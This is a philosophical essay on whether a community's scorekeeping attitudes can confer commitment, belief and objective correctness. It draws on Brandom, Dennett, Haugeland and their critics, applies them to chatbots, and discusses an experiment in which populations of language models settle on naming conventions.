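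Simonelli's route avoids that objection because, if mastery of a word's role is enough for understanding, a model can understand "red" without having undertaken any commitment. But mastery is an ability, and whether a model has it doesn't depend on how anyone keeps score. So a defender of machine understanding who takes this route no longer needs steps 2 and 3, and has given up the idea that a speaker means something because scorekeepers properly treat it a certain way. To keep that idea, a defender has to find the commitment in something other than the model's skill with inferences.

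## A chess computer and the difference between attributed and original intentionality

Perhaps the model is committed to what it says simply because people hold it to what it says. Philosophers were already arguing about a similar idea in the 1970s, using the example of a chess computer.

Suppose a woman playing against a chess computer leaves her queen where a bishop can take it, and wants to predict the computer's reply. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to do this. From the physical stance, she would use the laws of physics to trace the effects of her key press through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for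 even their designers to predict this way. So she takes the intentional stance and assumes that the computer has information about where the pieces are, has the goal of winning, and will make the most rational move. She therefore predicts that it will take the queen, unless it can see that this would let her force checkmate.

The intentional stance is named after intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. The belief that a bishop can take a queen, for example, is about the bishop and the queen.

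Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs. The player makes the same prediction whether she calls what she attributes to it "beliefs" or "Intentional whatnots". She chooses her stance for practical reasons, and someone repairing the machine can switch to the physical stance without contradicting her. But Dennett added that having information has to mean more than storing it. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read has the information in it only in a weak sense, and the computer must have information in a stronger sense to use it in choosing a move.

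### Why Dennett sees no gap

A sceptic could accept the 1971 article and still say that the computer only behaves as if it had beliefs. Dennett later ruled out that reply in *True Believers*, which contrasts two views of belief. On one view, having a particular belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about a person's insides that an observer can often guess reliably. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which depends on interpretation. Dennett kept something of both, holding that beliefs are objective but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can detect them.

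Dennett writes that a true believer is just "a system whose behaviour is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy" (quoted in Veit 2022, *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*). On this definition, any system that people can properly treat as an intentional system is one, so if the strategy works on the chess computer, there is no further question about whether the computer has beliefs.

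This resembles step 2 of the scorekeeping argument, with belief in place of commitment, but Dennett uses "properly" differently from Brandom. Dennett considers the treatment proper if it predicts well, while Brandom considers it proper if it is correct by the standards of a practice in which people hold one another to what they say.

The difference shows when something goes wrong. If the computer ignores the queen, the player will suspect a trap, and if there isn't one, she will revise what she attributed to the computer and lower her opinion of its play. But when the baker who promised a cake without nuts hands over one with marzipan in it, the customer still counts him as committed to leaving out nuts, and she complains.

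### Why the chess computer's kind is second-class

Brandom discusses Dennett near the end of the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*. He likes Dennett's strategy of explaining what it is to have beliefs by starting with what it is to treat something as having them. But he objects that this explanation is incomplete, because treating something as a believer already takes a mind. When the player thinks that the computer has spotted her queen, her thought is itself about something. If the computer's intentionality comes from her attitude, hers has to come from somewhere too. A second interpreter could supply it, but then the second interpreter would need a third, and so on.

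Attributed intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because others interpret it, while original intentionality is aboutness that it has in its own right. Brandom regards the chess computer's attributed intentionality as second-class, since it depends on players who have original intentionality. Lauer (2009) makes the same distinction in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, writing that "not every understandable behaviour is understanding behaviour." His examples are a book and a computer screen. We can assess the signs on either as correct or incorrect, so they have content, but not for the book or the computer.

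A defender of Dennett can reply that the definition requires a system to be "predictable", not "predicted". A chess computer playing another computer in an empty room is still predictable. The 1971 article did give grounds for Brandom's complaint, since it counts a thing as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of somebody trying to predict it. But the later definition needs only a possible interpreter, so no regress starts. The drawback is that people are no longer special. As Veit explains, philosophers in Dennett's camp deny that original intentionality exists.

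### A community that interprets itself

Brandom wants to keep original intentionality, so he stops the regress differently, by having the interpreters interpret one another. Ben holds Ann to what she said about the bridge, Ann holds Ben to what he said about the van, and Cara keeps score on both. Each is a speaker because the others treat him or her as one. Their intentionality comes from being interpreted by one another, so nobody outside the group has to supply it. Original intentionality therefore belongs primarily to communities, and to Ann only as a member of one.

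This replaces a regress with a circle, and it is fair to ask whether that is an improvement. Circular arrangements can work, as money does. People can buy bread with banknotes because the shopkeeper expects other people to accept the notes from her, and they accept them for the same reason.

But the shopkeeper could already think and count before there were any banknotes, whereas Brandom is trying to explain thinking itself. So he can't start with thoughts like "Ann has committed herself to p". He starts with practical attitudes, such as a readiness to punish, which creatures could have before they had any concepts. Laurier, in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, argues that even these are best seen as intentional, though without conceptual content. That seems right, because a readiness to punish Ann for what she did is already about Ann. Laurier thinks Brandom can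 accept this and still count such simple aboutness as derivative. If he can't, the community builds on a kind of aboutness that it didn't create, and some animals and perhaps some machines may have it without belonging to any community.

Mutual interpreters form a community of speakers only if they keep track of one another's commitments, entitlements and incompatibilities. When two chess programs play each other, each works out its moves by assuming that the other will play well, and each rejects the other's illegal moves. This is a little like interpretation with sanctions. Brandom can still deny that the programs form a community of speakers, because neither makes claims, and nothing in the game is a reason for anything else in the way that "it's red" is a reason for "it's coloured".

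In the ninth and last chapter, Brandom returns to the outsider who studies such a community. An anthropologist in a village whose language she doesn't know might at first record only which sounds people make and when. To interpret one of those sounds as the claim that the well is dry, she has to treat it as something that could be false, that gives people a reason to fetch water from the river, and that rules out drawing water from the well. She also has to separate what the villagers are really committed to from what they think they are committed to, which she can do only by relying on her own beliefs about wells. Ben and Cara did the same with Ann. So although the anthropologist set out to interpret the villagers from outside, she has ended up keeping score on them the way they do with one another.

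Lauer thinks this chapter dissolves the problem of original intentionality instead of solving it. On his reading, any community of speakers can be viewed from two perspectives, that of a participant who holds others to norms and that of an observer who describes what they do, and neither reduces to the other. If he is right, someone who only describes a community will never find the fact that makes its intentionality original. Likewise, people who decline to talk to a machine as a participant could not settle by testing whether its intentionality is original.

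The collapse of interpretation into scorekeeping also raises the standard for treating a machine as committed. The anthropologist treats the villagers as keeping score themselves. A chess player doesn't treat the computer that way, and neither does somebody who checks a chatbot's answers for contradictions. To treat a chatbot as having original intentionality, people would have to treat it as holding them to things too. (Whether language models do anything like this is a separate question.)

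### Haugeland's map

*The Intentionality All-Stars*, a 1990 article by the American philosopher John Haugeland that Veit summarizes, assigns theories of intentionality to the bases on a baseball field. The neo-Cartesians on first base, such as Jerry Fodor, think that intentionality starts in the mind and that words get theirs from it. According to Haugeland, a mind differs from a page of text on this view because the symbols in a mind interact by processes of their own. The neo-behaviourists on second base, including Dennett and W. V. Quine, ask when it is useful to describe a system's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. The neo-pragmatists on third base, where Haugeland put Sellars, Brandom and himself, hold that original intentionality is a social institution.

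On the second-base view, too many things count as having beliefs and desires. Haugeland's example was a mousetrap, which someone could describe as wanting to kill a mouse and believing that one is within reach. Dennett accepted this consequence, writing that there is "no theoretically motivated threshold" between literal and metaphorical cases. The third-base view has the opposite problem. Haugeland conceded that it excludes all animals, robots without a social life and even human beings who grew up alone.

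Veit recommends denying that thoughts, sentences, programs or anything else has content, a position Haugeland's three groups mostly avoid. He compares our conviction that we have thoughts about things to the way an audience can't help hearing a ventriloquist's puppet as a speaker. His view would settle the argument about chatbots, since neither they nor people would have thoughts about anything, but few philosophers accept it.

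### Two towns with the same chatbot

An example shows the trouble for third base. The towns of Upton and Netherby each install a chatbot in the public library. The chatbots run the same program with the same weights, and would give the same answers to the same questions. In each town, someone asks about the ferry, and the chatbot answers that the last one leaves at ten.

In Upton, people hold the chatbot to what it has said. A resident points out that it's Sunday, and that the chatbot said earlier that nothing sails after eight on Sundays. The chatbot withdraws the claim. Until it can give a source, people won't rely on or repeat what it says about ferries. They also let it object to what they say, and feel obliged to answer when it does. In Netherby, people use the chatbot like a printed timetable. If the answer is wrong, they shrug, ring the harbour and tell the librarian that the machine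 needs fixing. Nobody there argues with it, though if anyone did, it would reply just as Upton's chatbot does.

Does the chatbot believe things in Upton but not in Netherby? The case makes an argument against the scorekeeping view:

1. The two chatbots are alike except in how people treat them.
2. People in Upton properly treat theirs as committed to what it says. People in Netherby don't, and they aren't making a mistake.
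3. If proper treatment by scorekeepers settles who is committed, then only Upton's chatbot is committed to anything.
4. If to believe something is to be committed to it, then only Upton's chatbot believes anything.
5. But things that differ only in how people treat them can't differ in whether they believe anything.

A defender might point out that step 2 of the scorekeeping argument, read strictly, doesn't imply that Netherby's chatbot lacks commitments. By that step, a speaker is committed *when* scorekeepers properly treat it as committed, which leaves open where the chatbot's commitments would come from. But on Brandom's theory, statuses come from attitudes. Lauer calls this the institution thesis, and if it is true, a machine that nobody has ever held to anything has no commitments.

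Line 5 is much more convincing for belief than for commitment. Many social facts depend on the setting. A nod at an auction can commit someone to buying a painting, while the same nod in the street outside is just a greeting. Similarly, perhaps Upton's chatbot really is committed to what it said about the ferry and Netherby's is not. But it is hard to accept that only one of them *believes* the ferry leaves at ten. The example therefore counts against step 1 of the scorekeeping argument as much as step 2, since step 1 treats believing as a kind of commitment.

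This difficulty doesn't arise for the other two bases on Haugeland's map. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for belief in a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. These are the same in both towns, so the right answer for one chatbot is also right for the other.

### Reasons instead of local custom

A defender of scorekeeping will probably first deny that both towns treat their chatbots properly. The defender can say that proper treatment is treatment people have good reason for, whatever the local habit. On this view, because the two chatbots behave the same way, people in Netherby have the same reasons as people in Upton but have failed to notice them.

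Much depends on what kind of reasons these are. *Large Language Models (2023)* argues that people are entitled to attribute mental states to one another because doing so is useful. Someone who sees a man running towards a bus stop and assumes he wants to catch the bus can predict that he will wave to the driver. According to the paper, such attributions help a community achieve its goals and need no other justification. But the two towns could have different goals. Upton may want to argue with its chatbot because arguing catches mistakes, while Netherby may want quick answers and a librarian to blame. If usefulness makes treatment proper, both towns are treating their chatbots properly, and the objection stands.

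Netherby could also defend its habits on principle. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that philosophically loaded words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are, and advises people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. People in Upton can't answer him by saying that it feels natural to treat the chatbot as a speaker. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Jacob Browning*, the philosopher describes 1940s research in which viewers watched simple shapes move around a screen and said that one of them wanted to get past another. A talking machine will trigger the same reaction much more strongly, whether or not it believes anything.

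So the reasons have to concern the chatbot itself. Perhaps it is proper to hold it to its word because it takes account of objections, withdraws claims that it can't support and keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. This gives both towns the same answer. But then those abilities make the chatbot committed, and the attitudes of the people in Upton do not. They have only noticed something about it that would be there without them. Brandom wanted to explain the status by the attitude, but this reply explains the attitude by something very close to the status. A defender may accept that, but the resulting theory is closer to second base than to third.

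### Patterns that were there all along

Dennett would also say that Netherby is missing something. In *True Believers* he imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman takes a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the path of every particle, and can't understand how the human did it so quickly. Dennett concludes that some patterns in human affairs show up only to someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argues that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it all, whether or not anyone has thought of the description.

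On this view, someone from Netherby who argued with Upton's chatbot would find the same pattern in its answers that Upton's residents did, so the residents didn't invent it. People can still be wrong about such patterns, as Browning's example of desert ants shows. The ants find their way home by counting their steps, but they do it so well that an observer might think they know where the nest is. When researchers lengthened the ants' legs with stilts for the walk back, the ants marched past the nest. An observer could have predicted this from "the ant counts its steps" but not from "the ant knows where its nest is."

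This is the best reply to the charge that attribution is arbitrary. It also suggests studying a chatbot by changing the setting and seeing which description still predicts what the chatbot does. In 1971 Dennett argued that anyone who attributes beliefs to a system must also suppose that it believes what follows from them, since otherwise the attributions would predict nothing. That sounds much like being committed to whatever follows from one's claims.

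But a pattern in what the chatbot does is not yet a commitment. The baker who left marzipan in the cake was bound by what he said, and he would still be bound if he forgot his promises every time and we could predict him better by ignoring them. A defender who relies on patterns can say that both chatbots have beliefs in Dennett's sense, and may well be right. The defender then has to give up step 1, or at least admit that "belief" in the conclusion no longer means what it meant in Brandom's theory.

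Another, smaller problem is that patterns limit which beliefs people can properly attribute, but sometimes allow more than one answer. Dennett accepted in *Real Patterns* that two interpreters could attribute quite different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, without any further fact to establish which of them was right.

### A manager whose orders become requests

Communities sometimes deny people a standing that they ought to have. The philosopher Quill Kukla gives an example in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014). Celia is a floor manager in a factory where nearly all the workers are men. She has the authority to give orders and gives them in the usual words, but the workers hear them as requests and think of complying as a favour. Kukla calls it discursive injustice when someone is entitled to perform a kind of speech act and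 does everything it normally takes, but because of who she is, others take it in a way that turns it into a different act.

A defender of scorekeeping can use this against the two-towns argument. Nobody thinks the workers' attitude takes away Celia's right to give orders. If the way people treat Celia doesn't settle what she is entitled to do, the way people treat Netherby's chatbot doesn't settle what it is committed to either. The people of Netherby may be failing to recognize the chatbot as a speaker, just as the workers fail to recognize Celia's right to give orders.

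However, Kukla gives the workers' reaction more power than this suggests. On Kukla's account, how others take an utterance helps to determine which speech act it is. The injustice is partly that Celia really does end up making requests, against her will. She keeps her entitlement because it comes from her job and the conventions that give managers authority, not from the workers. In the Netherby case, this would mean that the chatbot might be entitled to make claims about ferries and still not succeed in making any.

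The comparison also needs something to play the part of Celia's job. The company appointed her, and the workers know it. Nobody has appointed the chatbot to anything in Netherby, except to do what a timetable does. A defender could appeal to a wider practice, perhaps that of everybody who speaks English, and say that anyone who talks this way counts as making claims. But whether that practice extends to machines is what Upton and Netherby disagree about. (It is also unclear whether a whole community, and not just one town, could be wrong about such a thing.)

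Older cases of exclusion are a bigger problem for Brandom than for his critics. American courts once refused to hear testimony from enslaved people against white defendants. We say that the courts were wrong, and the natural explanation is that these people could see what had happened and answer questions about it like anyone else. They already had beliefs before the courts changed their rules. Brandom can reply that they held one another to their word all along, and so had a community of their own. That is certainly true, but it doesn't sound like the reason the courts were wrong. The courts were wrong about what these people were already like, which is hard to explain with an account that begins with attitudes.

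### What would the machine have to be like?

Each of these replies gives both towns the same answer only by appealing to something about the chatbot that doesn't depend on either town. Browning's *Intentionality All-Stars Redux* lists what that something might be. It adapts Haugeland's map to language models and turns the positions into conditions, taken from Immanuel Kant, that a speaker has to meet for its words to be about the world. First base is a grasp of logical form, such as knowing which of two boxes is the red one and what a "not" does to a sentence. Second base is rational behaviour, which means using beliefs about the world to pursue a goal. Browning adds a shortstop, the fielder between second and third, for the grasp of an objective world that a speaker can be wrong about. Third base is a unified self that lasts over time and takes responsibility for what it says.

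Browning told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that language models fail these tests, though he allows that they are very competent with words. Some of his evidence is out of date. He says that early models turned "man bites dog" into the more common "dog bites man", and that models still can't handle negation reliably. In a favourite example from a 2022 paper, a model that has to get a couch onto a roof without stairs or a pulley suggests inflating the couch so that it floats up. Current models write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line, and a misplaced "not" would make any of these proofs fail. Models also carry out software projects that take many hours and many changes of plan. They may still understand physical objects poorly, but showing this now requires newer examples.

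The condition on third base is different, because better performance wouldn't obviously meet it. Browning thinks that making a claim requires a lasting self that is responsible for its beliefs, and that a next-token predictor can't be one. On that view, neither town's chatbot believes that the ferry leaves at ten, and Upton's residents are wrong to treat theirs as if it did. That may be correct, but people in Upton already hold the chatbot responsible, and it already withdraws claims it can't defend, so Browning has to say what more taking responsibility involves.

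## Greetings, huts and the mass of the universe: can a community's attitudes fix what is correct?

Taking responsibility for a claim means at least accepting that it could be wrong. Upton's residents can tell their chatbot that it is wrong about the last ferry, and the harbour office can tell the residents that they are wrong too. But if normative statuses come from attitudes, as Brandom holds, it is hard to see how everybody could be wrong at once.

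In *Making It Explicit* Brandom contrasts a greeting with the mass of the universe. A visitor or a child can get a tribe's greeting gesture wrong, but the tribe as a whole can't, because whatever gesture its members all treat as the greeting is the greeting. By contrast, everyone could agree on a figure for the mass of the universe and still be wrong. Astronomers once estimated the matter in galaxies mostly from the light of the stars. Nearly all of them now think that this missed most of it, and the estimates would have been just as wrong if nobody had noticed.

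Claims need the second kind of correctness, and on Brandom's theory inferences need it too, because he explains a claim's content by its inferences. For centuries most educated Europeans would have accepted the step from "this stone is ten times as heavy as that one" to "it will fall much faster". If attitudes settled which inferences are good, that step would have been good until people changed their minds, but it was bad all along. A theory that doesn't allow for such mistakes can't explain what people mean, so there is little point in asking whether it also covers machines.

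### A leaf, a hut and a beating

Brandom begins with the easier kind of norm and tries to work up to the harder one. He imagines a community in which only people who show the right sort of leaf may enter a certain hut. The others beat anyone who enters without one with sticks. Nobody needs to have stated the rule. The others' readiness to beat intruders is the attitude, and being permitted to enter is the status it creates.

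The beating is an external sanction, since an observer could describe it fully without mentioning right or wrong. This matters because critics, including the American philosopher Gideon Rosen, have objected that the ordinary idea of a sanction already contains the idea of a norm. A beating from a mugger hurts as much as a beating for breaking a rule, but it isn't a punishment. Lauer explains that Brandom can avoid this objection by using a less demanding notion from the psychology of learning. In this sense, to sanction behaviour negatively is to respond in a way that makes it less likely in future. Animals often do this to one another without any concept of a rule.

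Other sanctions are internal to the norms. In a second community, nobody beats the intruder, but he loses his permission to attend the weekly festival. His punishment is a change in what he may do, so an observer has to use normative words to describe it. Losing that permission may mean that the others will beat him if he attends anyway, in which case the beating comes one step later. Or it may mean that he will lose another permission, and another if he ignores that. Brandom allows that a practice could go on like this indefinitely, with "norms all the way down".

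Scorekeeping works mostly through internal sanctions. When Ann can't defend her claim about the bridge, Cara stops treating her as entitled to it, and Ann can no longer use it to support anything else.

This improves on the example of the sticks, but it doesn't yet explain how a whole community could be wrong about the mass of the universe. The villagers could have a complicated system of permissions and still have the final say on every one of them, as they do on their greeting. Lauer makes a related point about games. Chess players keep track of which moves each side may make, and a move can be correct or incorrect, but no move is true or false. Adding contact with the world doesn't fix this, because a footballer who passes to a running teammate is responding to things around him and still hasn't said anything. Lauer concludes that Brandom has no right to speak of claims and reasons in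 the first half of his book, because he hasn't yet explained how a whole community can be wrong.

### When everyone agrees

The simplest way to get from attitudes to correctness is to let the community decide. The British philosopher Crispin Wright defended a view of this sort in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980). If Ann calls a lime red, her mistake consists in being out of step with other speakers. The community as a whole has nobody to be in or out of step with, so it has no standard to meet. On this view, a standard beyond all possible agreement would be useless, since nobody could consult it.

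John McDowell objected in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) that Wright's account is incompatible with our ordinary thought that the lime was green whether or not anyone would ever have agreed about it. McDowell also argued that the account can't explain how an individual could be mistaken. If nothing makes the community's verdicts correct or incorrect, then at bottom there are only a lot of people who make the same noise when they see the same things. Ann's different noise makes her unusual, but it is hard to see why it makes her wrong.

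Brandom agrees that communal agreement is too weak a standard. He also objects that talk of what "the community" accepts treats it as one large person, when only its members assess anything. He rejects the appeal to an ideal community at the end of inquiry, which Reinikainen compares to the view of the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce.

### Objectivity from two lists

Instead, Brandom looks for the standard in how individuals keep score on one another. He thinks the idea of objective correctness comes from the difference between Cara's two lists for Ann: the commitments Ann would acknowledge and those Cara thinks Ann has really undertaken.

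Reichard (2010), in *Brandom's Pragmatist Inferentialism and the Problem of Objectivity*, discusses an example of Brandom's that illustrates the gap. A speaker says that the historian Henry Adams believes the inventor of the lightning rod didn't invent it. On one reading, she is accusing Adams of contradicting himself. On the more natural reading, she is attributing to him only the belief that Benjamin Franklin didn't invent the lightning rod. The description of Franklin as its inventor is hers, and she has to answer for it. So a single sentence can combine what Adams would acknowledge with what the speaker takes to be the facts.

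Scorekeepers all make this distinction about one another, so no individual's or group's attitudes settle what is correct. Brandom concludes that objectivity is a matter of "the structure, not the content" of the scorekeepers' perspectives.

He backs this up with an argument about two inferences, which Reinikainen sets out. If a scorekeeper couldn't tell the facts from her own claims, both of these would be good inferences from her point of view:

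- No first-person ignorance: p → I claim that p.
- No first-person error: I claim that p → p.

The first would make Ann omniscient and the second infallible. Both preserve commitment, since anyone who claims p is committed to p, but neither preserves entitlement. If Ann has just said that the universe has mass M, she is entitled to say "I claim that the universe has mass M", but that doesn't entitle her to say that the universe has mass M.

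The two sentences also exclude different things. Let I(p) be the set of claims incompatible with p. If p and "I claim that p" had the same content, then on Brandom's theory I(p) would equal I(I claim that p). But "no creature capable of making claims ever evolved" is incompatible with Ann's claiming anything, yet compatible with the universe's having mass M. And "the universe has twice that mass" is incompatible with p, but not with Ann's claiming p, as Ben can see if he thinks she is wrong.

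Reichard finds a weakness in that last step. Ben can distinguish what Ann believes from what is true, but Brandom needs Ann to draw the same distinction about herself. Reichard argues that Ann could keep track of everyone's errors, and even of the errors other people attribute to her, while judging them all by her own opinions and never noticing that these are opinions too. If Brandom replies that Ann must already understand that believing something doesn't make it true, he presupposes what he set out to explain.

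One possible reply is that people change their minds, so Ann can look back on her earlier claims the way Ben looks at them. Reichard answers that changing one's mind already requires the ability to tell beliefs from facts. He also imagines someone so persuasive that he wins over everyone he meets, never has to revise anything, and so never becomes aware that he might be wrong. Such a person is hard to believe in, though, because sooner or later he would discover a mistake without anyone disagreeing with him, for example by tripping over a step he was sure wasn't there.

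### What the world contributes

In that case the step corrects him, and no other speaker is needed. Reinikainen argues that Brandom's official account leaves this out, and distinguishes three grades of norm. A norm is attitude-immanent for a community if its members can't all be wrong about how to apply it, as with the greeting. It is attitude-transcendent if they can all be wrong. It is properly objective if the things the claims are about help determine which applications are correct.

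Brandom's argument about the two inferences establishes at most attitude-transcendence, which means that being correct is different from being taken to be correct. It doesn't show what makes anything correct. The argument is compatible with nothing making anything correct, or with an evil demon doing so. Reinikainen credits Ronald Loeffler with a similar worry. Someone who treats two claims as incompatible may be trying to describe a single object that can't be both ways, but she may equally be obeying a ban on saying both sentences.

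One of Brandom's examples suggests how the world could constrain a person's commitments. A woman expects every sour liquid to turn litmus paper red. She tastes a liquid, finds it sour, dips the paper in and sees it turn blue. She is now committed to the paper being both red and blue, so she has to give something up, most likely her general expectation. Nobody else has challenged her; the conflict arose from the liquid's effects on her tongue and the paper, together with her own commitments.

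Reinikainen thinks that this gives Brandom what he needs only if the world already has the kind of structure that claims have. An object can't be red and blue all over, and a speaker may not claim that it is both. Brandom came to treat these as two sides of one relation of incompatibility, a doctrine he calls conceptual realism. Reinikainen finds that *Making It Explicit* relies on this doctrine but gives no independent argument for it. This is awkward because Brandom hoped to explain in that book how language represents the world without relying on much metaphysics.

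Brandom denies that conceptual realism makes the universe depend on people who talk about it. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000), a reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he says that facts don't depend causally on thinkers, and that the universe had its mass long before anyone made a claim about it. The practice of making claims comes first only in the order of understanding, meaning that we explain what a fact is by explaining what it is to claim something.

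This seems right, but it means that attitudes determine less here than they did at the hut. The villagers' attitudes make a leaf necessary. The astronomers' attitudes determine that they are talking about mass and that evidence counts for or against what they say, but not how much mass there is. If so, a community can set up a practice of judging claims by the facts without being able to decide what the facts are, and "properly" in the scorekeeping argument can't mean "in the way the community has settled on", even if the community includes everyone.

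### Reduction or a circle

Brandom still has to explain how attitudes could create any norms, including the one about the hut. Kiesselbach's *Constructing Commitment* (2012) presents the standard objection as a dilemma. If Brandom describes the attitudes in non-normative terms, they aren't enough to determine what anyone is committed to, but if he uses normative terms, he is explaining norms with norms. Kiesselbach elsewhere traces the dilemma to Rosen's *Who Makes the Rules around Here?* (1997).

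Suppose the villagers have beaten everyone who ever entered the hut without an oak leaf. Their behaviour fits the rule "only with an oak leaf", but it fits "only with an oak leaf until the old chief dies, and then with any leaf" equally well. The problem of the pupil and his series of numbers therefore applies to how people punish as well as to what they do, since a disposition to beat people is only one more regularity.

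Brandom hopes to take a middle road by using normative words from the start but treating the norms as implicit in what people do. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, says the proposal has to escape the regress of rules without reducing norms to mere regularities in behaviour. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that it doesn't escape this dilemma even as Brandom himself understands it. The objection has force, because a theorist who says that the oak-leaf rule is implicit in the villagers' practice still hasn't explained why the practice contains that rule rather than the one about the chief.

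She could say that the villagers beat people *correctly* only when the intruder has no oak leaf. That picks out the right rule, but it assumes a standard of correctness for beatings. Brandom says something similar. For developed practices, he appeals to which sanctions would be appropriate, and he accepts that his vocabulary is normative throughout. He thinks the most basic level could be reduced to learned dispositions, but that his theory doesn't require this.

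Whether this is a vicious circle depends on what Brandom was trying to explain. Lauer thinks both groups of critics misread the project. On his reading, Brandom is trying to say what people have to do to count as speaking, not to translate talk of beliefs and meanings into other terms. In the same way, someone can explain what counts as a serve or as winning a set without playing tennis. Lauer calls this "expressive bootstrapping", a phrase from Brandom's later work. The project is modest enough to avoid the charge of reduction, provided that the description picks out all and only those who speak.

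Lauer admits that an outside observer would not be satisfied. She sees villagers distinguish what is correct from what people take to be correct, but to her this is only some villagers having one attitude and some having another. McDowell worries that such a practice could be "just a game". Brandom replies that its structure makes it very likely that the players treat one another as thinkers. Lauer goes further and says that it makes no sense to suppose that players who consistently and with good reason treat one another as thinkers are wrong, because a being under the illusion that it thinks would have to be thinking. He adds that a visitor from space who watched people from the outside would have the same doubts about us.

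So Lauer tells the observer to stop observing and join in, as the anthropologist ended up doing in her village. He compares observing to standing on a diving platform in the middle of a pool, and joining in to being in the water. From the platform the observer can see the shape of the pool and patterns among the swimmers, but she has to get back in to swim.

This is convincing about people, whom nobody seriously doubts, but it is less helpful in doubtful cases. A small child joins in wholeheartedly with her dolls, answering for them and scolding them for lying. Lauer would say that the dolls lack the structure that an observer could check for, and that is surely right. But then a good deal depends on what an observer can see from outside, and people who can't agree whether a chatbot has that structure won't settle the question by joining in.

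Kiesselbach defends Brandom differently. In *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, he suggests that the attitudes of several agents can validate one another, and that a theorist who calls some of these attitudes appropriate is expressing an attitude of her own. The circularity is then in the practice, not in the explanation of it. So nobody can report neutrally that a group has norms. An engineer who says that a group of machines has started to hold its members to their commitments would also be taking a side on whether the machines should do so.

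### Is commitment a norm at all?

Both defences assume that the entries on the score are normative. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that commitment is normative. Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Laurier argues that at least one of these comparisons must fail, because anyone who is obliged to do something is permitted to do it, whereas a speaker can be committed to a claim that she isn't entitled to make. Commitment also doesn't seem to supply reasons. A man who has said that he will kill his neighbour may in some sense be committed to doing it, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to.

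Laurier next points out that, on Brandom's account, anyone committed to "the sky is red" is thereby committed to "the sky is not blue". She can't avoid having the second commitment, so it would be odd to say that she *ought* to have it. But she can refuse to acknowledge it, and that would be irrational. So the normative relation, where people can go right or wrong, holds between a commitment and an act of acknowledging one, or perhaps just between two such acts. Laurier would therefore rebuild the theory around acknowledgements.

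But acknowledging something is itself an intentional act, and Brandom wanted to explain intentional acts and states in terms of commitments. He can fall back on his comparison with strikes in baseball, which preserves the scorekeeping account but makes the recorded commitments look even less like beliefs. If Laurier is right, people who want to know whether a machine is bound by norms should pay less attention to the commitments they have attributed to it and more to what it acknowledges.

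### Creatures that copy one another

The communities discussed so far consist of people, who might bring their norms with them. Haugeland's conformists, whose story Lauer retells, are imaginary early hominids without language or thought, so they have no norms to bring. Each conformist tends to copy what the others do. Each is also censorious, meaning that it encourages the others to copy and discourages them from doing anything different. This takes no idea of a rule, only the sort of response that trains an animal.

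Over time such a group will come to behave uniformly. Suppose most of them happen to drink from the stream above the big rock. The young copy them, and any that drink below it get a nip. The pattern now helps to sustain itself, because the nips depend on what the others already do. Lauer is willing to call such patterns norms in a plain sense. But he thinks nothing in the story separates the conformists from a flock of hens with a pecking order, and he mentions a doubt about whether they have norms at all. The story equates what is wrong with what is unusual, much as McDowell said Wright's view did.

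Even if these are norms, they are only like the norms for greeting. If the whole group starts drinking below the rock, that becomes the right place to drink. The water there may make them all ill, but nothing they do amounts to treating the old place as the right one all along.

### Language models that settle on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli describe an experiment on language models that resembles Haugeland's story. They set up groups of 24 to 200 agents, all copies of the same language model. In every round, the software paired agents at random and asked each to choose a "name" from a list of letters or meaningless strings. Both agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see a short record of its own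 recent rounds, but had no information about the rest of the group, not even that it existed.

At first the agents chose many different names. Over repeated rounds, one name spread until nearly the whole group used it, although no agent was in charge and none had seen more than a few others' choices. The researchers repeated this with several models, from Meta's Llama family and from Anthropic, and a convention formed each time.

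They also found that groups settled on some names more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference on their first choice. This bias arose from the interactions, so testing agents alone could not have revealed it. In another experiment, they added agents that always chose the same alternative name. Once there were enough of these agents, all the others switched to that name. The number needed varied a great deal with the model and with the name the group had already adopted.

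The switch shows that the names are what Reinikainen calls attitude-immanent, meaning that the group's attitudes determine which name is correct. After the switch, the new name was the correct one, and the group had neither corrected a mistake nor made one. A determined minority might likewise persuade every astronomer to accept a smaller figure for the mass of the universe, but the mass itself would not change.

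It is doubtful whether the groups even have norms of that kind. A villager who enters the hut without a leaf is beaten for it. But when an agent departed from the shared name, both members of the pair lost points, including the one that had kept to it, so the penalty didn't single out either as having done something wrong. The penalty also came from a scoring rule that the researchers wrote, whereas Haugeland's conformists punish deviation themselves. The agents adapted to one another, which is good evidence of a convention, but the design gave them no way to object to one another's choices, so the result is rather poor evidence of sanctions.

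The models in the experiment are old by now, and stronger ones would probably coordinate faster. But even a group of stronger models couldn't discover that it had chosen the wrong name, because in this game no name on the list can be wrong in the way that a figure for the mass of the universe can be.

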